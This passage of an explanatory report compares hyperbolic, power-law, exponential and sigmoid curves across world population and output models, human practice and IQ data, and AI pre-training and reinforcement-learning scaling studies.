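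Wright's law fits this scheme if performance means output per dollar. The relative growth rate of performance is then proportional to annual production and inversely proportional to performance raised to the power 1/w. With w = 0.32 and constant production, b is about -3.1. Lower costs may increase sales, which offsets some of the damping. If every 1% gain in performance raised annual sales by 3.1%, the two effects would cancel and growth would be exponential. A stronger sales response would make growth hyperbolic, even though each doubling of cumulative production would still cut the cost by only 20%.

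### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster and colleagues found an exponent of 0.99 for world population, which corresponds to a b of almost exactly 1. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that they chose the day, 13 November 2026, as a joke because it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

To show how reliable the date was, Von Foerster and colleagues worked out what earlier rulers could have predicted from the population data of their time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of the 1960 estimate, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Each error was between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining until that date. But population growth was still speeding up long after all three had died, so their predictions could not have tested how the acceleration would end. Extended into the past, the formula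 gives a population of one person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

Demographers soon objected that the formula was suspiciously simple and had no model behind it, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). Later fits to more data gave exponents from 0.7 to 1.

Accounts of when population left the curve differ by decades. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) puts the end of accelerating growth around 1970 and suggests better education as a possible cause. Yet Umpleby's 1987 article was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says that population was still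 ahead in 1994. The earlier dates fit the growth rate, and the later ones fit the size of the population, which fell behind the curve about three decades after the growth rate peaked.

Yakovenko refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, which is a straight line when b = 1. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000. If extended, it reaches zero in 2030, which would mean an infinite population, close to the date originally predicted. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve that would have led to only 0.8 billion people today. This suggests that the hyperbola describes about three centuries of growth rather than the two thousand years it seemed to fit. He attributes the change in growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

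After 2000, the points bend away from the line, so 1/N does not reach zero. Yakovenko fits these points with a formula that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations figure was already 8.25 billion in October 2025, although he used World Bank data, which run slightly lower. The formula assumes a symmetrical decline after the peak, but the data end in 2023, too early to test this.

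### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the population hyperbola. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea without using it up, so the growth rate of technology rises with the number of people. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes Kremer's model as an adaptation of an earlier one by the demographer Ronald Lee.

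Kremer also assumed that income per person stays near subsistence, as Malthus had argued, so better technology increases population without raising living standards. In the simplest case, the relative growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population grows in proportion to technology. The relative growth rate of population is then also proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1.

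Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. His estimates of b included 1.03 and, for data ending in 1960, 1.22. They agree approximately with the simple case, but most of the data are rough reconstructions of prehistoric populations.

The Malthusian step later failed. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, while people became richer. Roodman cites the argument that better technology raised the value of education, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. More people could still have produced more ideas, but those ideas no longer led to faster population growth.

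Economic output might have kept following a hyperbola after population stopped. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev attributes the growth of both up to the 1970s to feedback between technology and population. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 follows 1/(T - t)² almost perfectly. On that curve, halving the time left before T quadruples output, while population on its own hyperbola only doubles, so output per person also doubles.

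A rising growth rate does not always lead to infinity at a finite date. In Lee's model, the relative growth rate rises with the logarithm of N, so growth keeps accelerating but N stays finite at every date. Roodman also describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which world output is a sum of exponentials with different growth rates. The faster ones start small and overtake the slower ones in turn, which reproduces the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Over a long period, the sum can look like a hyperbola, although each exponential grows at a constant percentage rate.

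### Roodman's random histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) asks how likely output is to reach infinity if history is partly a matter of luck. He explains the feedback with a small example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles all four, the added labour, capital and skills double output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large and raises each input from 2 to 6, so output grows ninefold, to 36, after quadrupling in the first round.

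His statistical model adds random shocks and depreciation to the hyperbolic equation. He fitted it to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one of the 20 he plotted, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

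For his preferred data, b is 0.55 and the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Starting from output in 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite in the model is about 1 in 10^69. The date changes with the data, as the table shows.

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
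| The same series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient estimates make little difference to when the model reaches infinity. Roodman scaled those estimates up and down by large factors, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Recent growth matters much more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 made the date 16 years later, a delay almost as long as the period added.

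The model's errors also follow a pattern. Roodman refitted it for each date he wanted to predict, using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low values would occur in random order. The Industrial Revolution was therefore faster than the model predicts, and growth since then has been slower and steadier. The fits to output per person are much worse, with the median simulation reaching infinity by 6600 BCE.

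Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which favours an exponential over a hyperbola. Roodman replies that economists have no equally simple explanation for steady growth. Standard models produce steady growth by assuming that technology or the labour force grows at a fixed rate, regardless of the rest of the economy. When he let every input depend on output, steady growth almost never occurred, and inputs instead exploded or dwindled. Inputs could explode even as new ideas became harder to find, because a larger economy can spend more on looking for them.

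Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something important, such as the time innovations take to spread, changes in how people invest, or the supply of energy and natural resources. He still thinks output could rise enormously, most plausibly through AI. But when he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, explosive growth in the simulation used them up and output collapsed to zero.

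## Learning curves and cognitive growth in people

People who practise a task get faster much as manufacturing gets cheaper under Wright's law, and psychologists long described this improvement as a power law. Many who looked at individual learners instead of group averages found other curves, including sigmoids and sudden jumps.

### The power law of practice

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom set out the power law of practice in a chapter of *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), edited by John Anderson. The law is T = B N^(-a), where T is the time taken on trial N, B is the time for the first trial and a is the learning rate. If the first trial takes 100 seconds and a is 0.5, trial 100 takes 10 seconds and trial 10,000 takes one second. The law applies to the time for a fixed task at a fixed level of accuracy, because people can go faster by making more mistakes.

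Newell and Rosenbloom traced the power law of practice back to a 1926 study in which people drew paths through mazes they could see only in a mirror. They compared curves on data from 15 experiments on motor skills, perception, memory, complex routines and problem solving. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that Newell and Rosenbloom averaged each data set across participants and found that a power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15. Proponents of several influential theories of learning then treated the power law as a fact they had to explain.

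One of the longest records comes from a task with ten lights and ten buttons. On each trial, at least one light is on, and the participant presses the matching buttons. There are 1,023 possible patterns. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) report in *Learning by Chunking* that response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials.

Rosenbloom and Newell explained the law by supposing that people learn to treat groups of lights as single units, or chunks. In their theory, people learn chunks at a constant average rate, but larger chunks are useful less often. A given combination of two lights turns up on about a quarter of trials, while a given pattern of all ten turns up about once in a thousand. Each new chunk therefore tends to save less time than the ones before it. A simulation of 72,633 trials produced a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. To get this result, they had to assume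 that the learner formed a chunk at only 1% of opportunities. Otherwise the simulated learner would have mastered every pattern after three or four passes through the full set.

Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, give a more general form, T = A + b(N + P)^(-a), where A is the shortest time the learner can reach, b sets how much time practice can save, and P counts earlier practice on similar tasks. They wanted to predict how well trainee pilots would perform at the end of a course. When Roessingh tried the simple law in a training device, it predicted performance poorly, even though the literature reported excellent fits.

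They attribute part of the difference to log-log plots. If the law predicts 50 seconds and a trainee takes 75, the error is 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the same two numbers are 1.70 and 1.88, which differ by only 11%. A line can therefore pass close to every point on a log-log plot and still give poor forecasts of the time in seconds.

Roessingh and Hilburn also express the law in terms of practice time instead of trials, which can change which way the curve bends. The learner in the example above reaches trial 100 after about half an hour of continuous practice and can then do six trials a minute. The learner reaches trial 10,000 after about five and a half hours and can then do 60 trials a minute. Roughly ten times as much practice has made the learner ten times as fast, so speed rises in nearly a straight line. Gains in speed accelerate with practice time if a is above 0.5 and slow down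 if it is below 0.5.

### What individual learners do

In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted curves to individual learners' data instead of averages. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, their survey covered 40 data sets from 475 people in 24 experiments. An exponential described the learning better than a power law in more than 80% of individual cases.

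The exponential in this debate is T = A + b exp(-rN), where A is again the shortest possible time. Unlike the exponential growth of earlier sections, it levels off, because the exponential term is the gap between the learner's current time and A, which shrinks by a constant fraction with each trial. Under a power law with a floor, that fraction decreases in proportion to 1/N.

Suppose two learners each close 5% of their remaining gap on trial 10, one improving exponentially and the other following a power law with an exponent of 0.5. On trial 100, the exponential learner still closes 5% of the remaining gap and needs about 14 more trials to halve it. The power-law learner closes only 0.5% and needs 300 more trials.

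In 2018, Evans and colleagues, who included all three of the earlier critics, reanalyzed 17 of the data sets. They used a method that takes flexibility into account, to rule out that the exponential had fit better only because it was more flexible. They also allowed for a slow start, because some learners improve little at first. This puts a power law at a disadvantage, since it drops most steeply at the beginning.

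Their delayed exponential is T = A + b(d + 1)/(d + exp(rN)), where d sets the length of the delay. With d = 0, it is the ordinary exponential. With d above 1, it is an upside-down logistic curve, and the learner improves fastest at trial ln(d)/r. If d is 50 and r is 0.1, that is about trial 39, when the learner has closed about half of the gap. The learner has closed only 3% of it by trial 10 and 89% by trial 60.

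| Curve | Data sets in which it won |
|---|---|
| Delayed exponential | 11 |
| Ordinary exponential | 4 |
| Delayed power law | 2 |
| Ordinary power law | 0 |

The evidence for a delay was strong in nine of the 11 data sets that favoured the delayed exponential. In the four that favoured the ordinary exponential, the evidence against a delay was also strong, so a slow start is common but not universal. Two data sets, both on mental arithmetic, favoured the delayed power law, one of them very narrowly.

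The choice of curve also strongly affects estimates of the limit. For one participant practising a complex sequence of key presses, the exponential predicted that the typical time would eventually level off at 1.71 seconds. The power law predicted 0.11 seconds, which Evans and colleagues call implausible for such a task. The power law's estimate for the first trial was also unconvincing, at 15.9 seconds compared with 6.3 for the exponential.

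Some researchers still use power laws for practice data. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* fits them to the times of young adults with and without learning disorders, and the curves account for 74% of the variation. The fit is reasonable, but an exponential might fit just as well, so the result does not help decide between the two.

### How averaging produces a power law

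A group average can follow a power law even if nobody in the group does. In the table below, three people start with the same gap between their current time and their best possible time. They close it exponentially, at rates r of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03 per trial.

| Trials completed | Gap left, fast learner | Gap left, medium learner | Gap left, slow learner | Average gap left | Rate at which the average gap is closing, per trial |
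|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 61% | 86% | 56% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 37% | 74% | 39% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% | 23% | 4% |
| 40 | 0% | 2% | 30% | 11% | 3% |

Each learner's rate is constant, but the rate for the average falls from 14% to 3%. At first all three contribute to the improvement. The fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain, and by trial 40 nearly all further progress comes from the slow one.

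With a large group, the average can match a power law exactly. If the learners' rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, so that slow learners are more common than fast ones, the average gap after N trials is 10/(N + 10). This is the general power law with an exponent of 1 and ten trials' worth of earlier practice. A researcher who saw only the average might well look for a theory of why practice becomes less effective, even though each trial still closes the same fraction of a learner's remaining gap.

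Forgetting shows the same pattern. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* measured how people's memory for a sensation of balance fades. For individuals, a power law's typical error was on average 31% larger than an exponential's, but the difference was negligible when the researchers fitted a single curve to all 921 measurements.

A single person's data can also be an average of this kind. If someone's performance depends on several memory traces that fade exponentially at different rates, the combined effect can follow a power law. Fitting each person separately removes the differences between people, but not the differences between processes within one person. This may be why a power law best fit some of the mental arithmetic data, where Evans and colleagues suspect that learning happens on more than one timescale.

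### Sudden learning and smooth averages

Averaging can also hide jumps in individual performance. In 2004, Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined the records of individual animals in standard learning experiments, such as mice searching for a platform in a water maze. The group averages rose gradually and levelled off, but most individual animals went abruptly from untrained to well-trained performance, often in nearly a single step.

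Suppose that each member of a group jumps from 0% to 100% correct on a single trial. If the timing of the jumps follows a bell curve centred on trial 50, with a standard deviation of 10 trials, the group average is a sigmoid that reaches 16% at trial 40, 50% at trial 50 and 84% at trial 60. If each person who has not yet jumped instead has a 10% chance of doing so on each trial, the average rises fastest at the start, reaching 65% after ten trials and 88% after twenty.

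At trial 50, the midpoint of the sigmoid in this example, half the group has finished learning and the other half has not started, so the midpoint does not show how any individual learns. The average levels off because few learners are left to make the jump, although no individual learner slows down.

Human learning is sometimes just as abrupt. In alphabet arithmetic, people check statements such as F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F. After some practice they may remember the answer instead, and their response time drops sharply. Evans and colleagues examined data from a 2004 experiment by Timothy Rickard in which 71% of the practice series had a sharp transition. The delayed exponential fitted these data better than the ordinary one, but Evans and colleagues did not consider it adequate. In about half of all series, people occasionally went back to counting after they had started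 to rely on memory.

Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for such changes in a much larger data set. They analysed 25,280 learning curves, each with 500 scores, from people playing four games on the brain-training website Lumosity. A single power law accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the average curve for each game, but a series of power laws joined end to end fitted individual curves better.

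Donner and Hardy interpret each piece of a player's learning curve as a strategy. Players improve by smaller and smaller amounts until they try a new approach, do slightly worse for a while, and then usually surpass their old level. Younger players switched more often, even after allowing for differences in overall performance. Extrapolating from a player's current piece would predict a plateau and miss the next strategy, much as a forecaster can mistake the limit of one technical design for the limit of a field.

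These findings call for some caution. The method wrongly split about 18% of simulated curves that had only one piece. The sample included only people who had played a game at least 500 times, and they may not be typical learners. Hardy worked for the company that runs Lumosity. But the contrast between the averages and the individuals is large and is consistent with experiments on other tasks.

### Reading an aggregate curve

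An average learning curve can also change shape because people drop out. If half the pupils in a class always get 60% of answers right and the other half always get 80%, the class average is 70%. If the weaker half drops out, the average rises to 80% even though nobody has learned anything.

*Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that in Chinese classrooms, the share of correct attempts at a given pitch rose from 65.6% on the first practice to 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. Only 11.8% of the individual records continued to a thirtieth practice, so the apparent diminishing returns could reflect a change in which students were being measured. The researchers therefore recalculated the curve using only the records that reached a thirtieth practice.

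An aggregate curve can still be useful for predicting the aggregate. A teacher who wants to predict next month's class average does not need to know whether pupils learn gradually or in jumps, as long as next month's class resembles this month's. The curve misleads when someone uses it to explain how individuals improve or to estimate an individual's limit. The same applies to an average over many tasks, each of which may have its own jump and ceiling.

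### Ability in childhood

Practice curves cover hours or weeks of work on one task, while general mental ability changes over years. IQ, the usual measure of that ability, cannot show its growth in childhood because test designers set the average at 100 for every age group. A child who scores 100 at six and again at twelve has kept up with other children but can solve much harder problems at twelve.

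The number of correct answers rises with age, but the shape of the rise depends on the questions. If a child starts with about two correct answers on a test of 40 equally difficult questions, and the odds of answering each one correctly multiply by 2.7 every year, the scores in the following six years are about 5, 11, 20, 29, 35 and 38. These scores follow a logistic curve, even though the odds grow by the same factor each year. If the questions ranged widely in difficulty, the same child's scores would rise in a much straighter line.

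Some tests use a scale on which each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, however hard the question is. In 2002, John McArdle and colleagues used such a scale to follow several abilities from early childhood to old age. They described each ability with the difference between two exponentials, a curve that rises fastest at the start, slows to a peak and then declines. The curve is not a sigmoid because it has no early acceleration. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems peaked in early adulthood.

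Averages by age may still hide spurts in individual children. Teenagers have their growth spurts at different ages, for example, so average height rises more gradually during adolescence than a typical teenager's height does.

### The Flynn effect

The Flynn effect is the rise in IQ test scores from one generation to the next. The political scientist James Flynn drew attention to it in the 1980s by comparing how different generations did on the same tests. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek published a meta-analysis of almost four million people in 31 countries, covering the years 1909 to 2013. They found that IQ rose by about 2.8 points per decade overall. Scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems rose faster than scores on tests of acquired knowledge, and the overall gains had shrunk in recent decades.

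In some countries the rise has turned into a fall. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that Norwegian men's scores at military conscription increased up to the men born in the mid-1970s and then declined. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, so the main cause must be something that changed within families, such as schooling or how young people spend their time, rather than a change in the mix of families in the population.

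The direction of change can also differ between abilities. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues compared American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on several kinds of reasoning but rose on mentally rotating objects. A single curve for "intelligence" would combine these opposite trends.

Flynn doubted that the gains were simply gains in intelligence. At 2.8 points per decade, the average person in 1909 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. He thought it more likely that people had become used to the abstract and hypothetical thinking needed to do well on the tests. If so, scores could plateau because almost everyone had acquired this habit, even if human reasoning was not near a limit. The Norwegian scores also do not follow a sigmoid. A sigmoid fitted to the scores of men born before the mid-1970s could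 have predicted a plateau, but not the decline that followed.

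## Training curves of AI models

An AI model's learning curve is easier to study than a person's because developers can record the model's error throughout training, start several runs from the same model and measure the effort in arithmetic operations. Training has two main stages, and researchers usually fit different curves to them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and its error falls as a power law towards a floor. For the reinforcement learning that follows, researchers have proposed a sigmoid, a power law and a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

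### Pre-training loss and its floor

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The loss is the average of -ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model always gave that token a probability of 10%, its loss would be 2.3. At 20%, it would be 1.6.

The usual formula is L = E + D/C^B, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used for training ("compute"), and D and B are positive constants. It has the same form as Wright's law with a floor, E, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee", and more training cannot reveal which the writer chose.

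If the floor is 1.7, the loss starts at 2.7 and the exponent B is 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. The first thousandfold increase lowers the loss to about 2.05, and the next lowers it to about 1.83.

Two studies established this approach, as Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) recount in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows smooth power laws in model size, data and compute. This implied that, with fixed compute, developers should train larger models for fewer steps. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that many large models were trained on too little data for their size, and that developers should increase size and data in proportion. A loss curve therefore depends on how much compute developers use and how they divide it between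 model size and data.

Researchers still use Hoffmann's approach. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict moves in human chess games. They varied compute by a factor of a thousand, fitted a law of Hoffmann's form to the loss, and used it to predict the results of training runs they had not carried out. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the study does not show whether the law holds at the largest scales.

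### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of responses that earned a reward more likely. The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. Unlike loss, the pass rate has an upper limit, which is 100%.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these curves in this report. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model try each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps.

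They fitted the pass rate R with this formula:

R = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is a log-sigmoid, so it is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Most fits left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate rose quickly and almost in a straight line during that time.

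One run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. The pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law with a ceiling, R = A - D/C^B, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same data, which would mean that the model eventually got every answer right. When the fit started at 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's was still 0.645. The power law gave the correct ceiling only when it was fitted to late data, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

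The comparison was not entirely even, because Khatri and colleagues searched for the sigmoid's ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80. The sigmoid therefore could not have produced an estimate of 1.0, whatever the data. These limits probably did not create the estimate of 0.645, which is well inside them, but they would hide the uncertainty in a run whose data were compatible with a very high ceiling.

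### How the log-sigmoid relates to the other curves

The power law's failure makes sense once the log-sigmoid is broken into parts. Let s be the share of the eventual gain that the model has already made, so that s = (R - R0)/(A - R0). The formula then simplifies to:

s/(1 - s) = (C/Cmid)^B

The ratio of the gain made to the gain remaining is therefore a power law in compute over the whole curve. Fisher and Pry used the same ratio for market shares, where it grew exponentially with time.

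When C is far below Cmid, s is small and 1 - s is close to 1, so s is approximately (C/Cmid)^B, a rising power law with no sign of a ceiling. When C is far above Cmid, the remaining share, 1 - s, is approximately (Cmid/C)^B. Khatri and colleagues point out that the pass rate then approximately follows the power law with a ceiling, A - D/C^B, where D = (A - R0)Cmid^B.

The table compares the exact share with the two approximations for B = 1.7, the value in the 100,000-hour run.

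| Compute, as a multiple of Cmid | Log-sigmoid | Rising power law | Power law with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | below zero |
| 0.25 | 9% | 9% | below zero |
| 0.5 | 24% | 31% | below zero |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 76% | 325% | 69% |
| 4 | 91% | over 1,000% | 91% |
| 10 | 98% | over 5,000% | 98% |

On a logarithmic compute axis, a power law with a ceiling is steepest at the start and then flattens, while the log-sigmoid gets steeper until Cmid. To fit data from both sides of Cmid, the power law must be almost straight, which requires a small exponent and a high ceiling. This explains why leaving out the early data lowered the estimate from 1.0 to 0.74.

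When B is 1.7 and compute is far above Cmid, each 1.5-fold increase in compute halves the remaining gap, because 1.5^1.7 is almost exactly 2. Each doubling cuts the gap by 69%. With the same B, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 13 times as much compute.

If compute grows exponentially at a rate g, then (Cmid/C)^B equals exp(-gB(t - t0)), where t0 is the time when compute reaches Cmid. Substituting this into the formula gives a logistic curve in time with k = gB. For example, if compute quadruples every year and B is 1.7, k is about 2.4 a year, and going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes a little under two years.

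A single run usually has a fixed number of processors, so its compute grows linearly with time. With B = 1.7, progress per GPU-hour is fastest at 45% of Cmid, the compute at which the model has made half its gain. By then it has made about 21% of the gain. If B is 1 or less, progress per GPU-hour is fastest at the start, and the curve has no inflection on a linear axis.

### How much of the curve the fit had covered

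Cmid in the 100,000-hour run was 10,909 GPU-hours, well inside the fitted range. According to the formula, the model had made about 3% of its eventual gain at 1,500 GPU-hours and 93% at 50,000. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted almost the whole S-shape and forecast only the small remainder. The table shows the same calculation for two other kinds of run.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Cmid, GPU-hours | Fitted up to, GPU-hours | Share of gain made by then | Extended to, GPU-hours | Share of gain made by then |
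|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, large batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

In each case the curve had already bent strongly before the forecast began. The forecasts were useful, because a power law fitted to the same stretch of the longest run got the ceiling badly wrong. But they do not show that anyone can estimate the ceiling from the lower half of the curve. Far below Cmid, the data determine only the exponent B and the combination (A - R0)/Cmid^B, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint produces the same curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

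Near the end of a run, the ceiling estimate is quite stable. Khatri and colleagues repeated their standard run three times, and the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. In the longest run, fitting all the data from 0 to 100,000 hours raised the estimate only from 0.645 to 0.655.

Some older training recipes became unstable, and their pass rates fell instead of levelling off smoothly. One broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's responses ran over the length limit. With standard batches, training usually became unstable once the limit cut off 10–15% of responses.

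### When a straight line fits just as well

Many researchers cannot afford to train until the curve flattens. Shen and colleagues trained their chess models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, but most of these runs ended before saturation. They therefore used a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score.

The log-linear law is a local approximation to the log-sigmoid. At Cmid, the log-sigmoid's slope is B(A - R0)/4 per unit of ln C. If B is 1.7, a straight line through that point with the same slope stays within about three percentage points of the log-sigmoid between half of Cmid and twice Cmid, measured as a share of the total gain, A - R0. The line reaches the ceiling, A, at 3.2 times Cmid, where the log-sigmoid has completed 88% of the gain, and then rises above the ceiling.

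Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both laws beyond the data used to fit them. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to scores from the first 200 training steps on five benchmarks: three in mathematics, one in coding and one in planning. They then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to almost twice that of the first 200 steps.

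The straight line and the log-sigmoid often fit almost equally well over the fitted range. The share of variation they explained differed by at most four percentage points on any benchmark, and the straight line did slightly better in three of the ten comparisons. During the extra training, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The model that had also trained on code levelled off, and its results on the mathematics and planning benchmarks were closer to the log-sigmoid.

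The second model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 14.3% before training to 46.2% at step 200. The fitted straight line, which adds about 6.6 points for every doubling of compute, predicted substantial further progress, while the fitted log-sigmoid, which has a ceiling of 46.6%, predicted almost none. Both fit the data up to that point closely, with the straight line explaining 98.1% of the variation and the log-sigmoid 98.7%.

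The fitted ceilings sometimes depended heavily on the measure of effort. On the coding benchmark, the second model's ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues used GPU-hours but 38.0% when they used training steps, and the curve's midpoint moved from beyond the fitted data to step 57 of 200. On AIME 2025, the ceiling barely changed, from 35.8% to 36.2%. Cheng and colleagues warn that their fitted ceilings describe the curve's shape over a limited range and do not establish a long-run limit.

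The paper also reports that in April 2026, Meta found log-linear gains for its model Muse Spark as the number of reinforcement learning steps increased. Meta measured these gains on the training problems, where scores can keep rising even if the model gets no better at new problems. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so the straight line must eventually bend. Meta's result applies to the range it measured and does not rule out a log-sigmoid.

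### A power law in the error rate

Tan and colleagues fitted another curve, in which the share of wrong answers falls as a power of compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error from 80% to 40%. The next two tenfold increases cut it to 20% and then 10%. The share of correct answers therefore rises from 20% to 60%, 80% and 90%. A log-linear law fitted to the first two scores would give 100% for the third.

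The experiments used mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A fit to the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning rate of the largest model well, and data from the early part of individual runs predicted the later part. The law explained more than 99% of the variation, and it fitted models from the Llama 3 family about as well.

This formula has no floor for the error, so it assumes that enough training would bring the pass rate to 100%. The data do not test that assumption, because the largest Qwen model peaked at about 59% correct on the held-out problems and the largest Llama model at about 50%. Khatri and colleagues' power law for the 100,000-hour run also predicted a perfect score when the fit included early data, even though the pass rate levelled off near 65%.

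Tan and colleagues did find saturation in another variable, model size. In their formula, the error falls as C^(-k), where k = Kmax/(1 + N0/N) and N is model size, so k is a log-sigmoid in N with an exponent of 1. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew more slowly above 32 billion parameters. Only one Qwen model was larger than that, so the limit Kmax is uncertain.

### Why training could produce an S-shape

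Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes which strategies an AI model uses. In their simplified mathematical model, the AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They analyse a case with one training problem, in which the AI no longer gets better at carrying out a strategy and improves only by choosing better ones. The probability p of picking a strategy that works then grows at a rate nearly proportional to p²(1 - p)².

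Growth is slow at first because the AI rarely picks a working strategy and has few successes to learn from. It is slow again near the end because few failures remain. While p is small, the growth rate is roughly proportional to p², as in hyperbolic growth with b = 1. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, so the gap falls roughly as 1/C. The same process can therefore look hyperbolic at the start and like a power law with a ceiling at the end.

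The log-sigmoid and the straight line both only approximate this process, but Cheng and colleagues prove that their errors are small over a narrow enough range. In one example where p rises from 65% to 95%, the error is at most about 4.9 percentage points for the log-sigmoid and 1.8 for the straight line. The theory helps explain why both laws fit well, but it gives no general reason to prefer the log-sigmoid for extrapolation. This simple case also cannot fully describe real training, because the gap shrank faster than 1/C in the 100,000-hour run.

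### Ceilings that move

A fitted ceiling applies only to the training recipe, model and dataset used to estimate it. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling several times by changing how they trained. In an early version of their recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The estimate of 0.52 could therefore have been accurate for the original recipe but too low for the same model trained with more precise arithmetic.

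Allowing longer responses had a similar effect. When the model could write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but Cmid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the model with shorter responses would have made 79% of its eventual gain and the one with longer responses only 18%. A comparison at that point would have favored the model with the lower ceiling.

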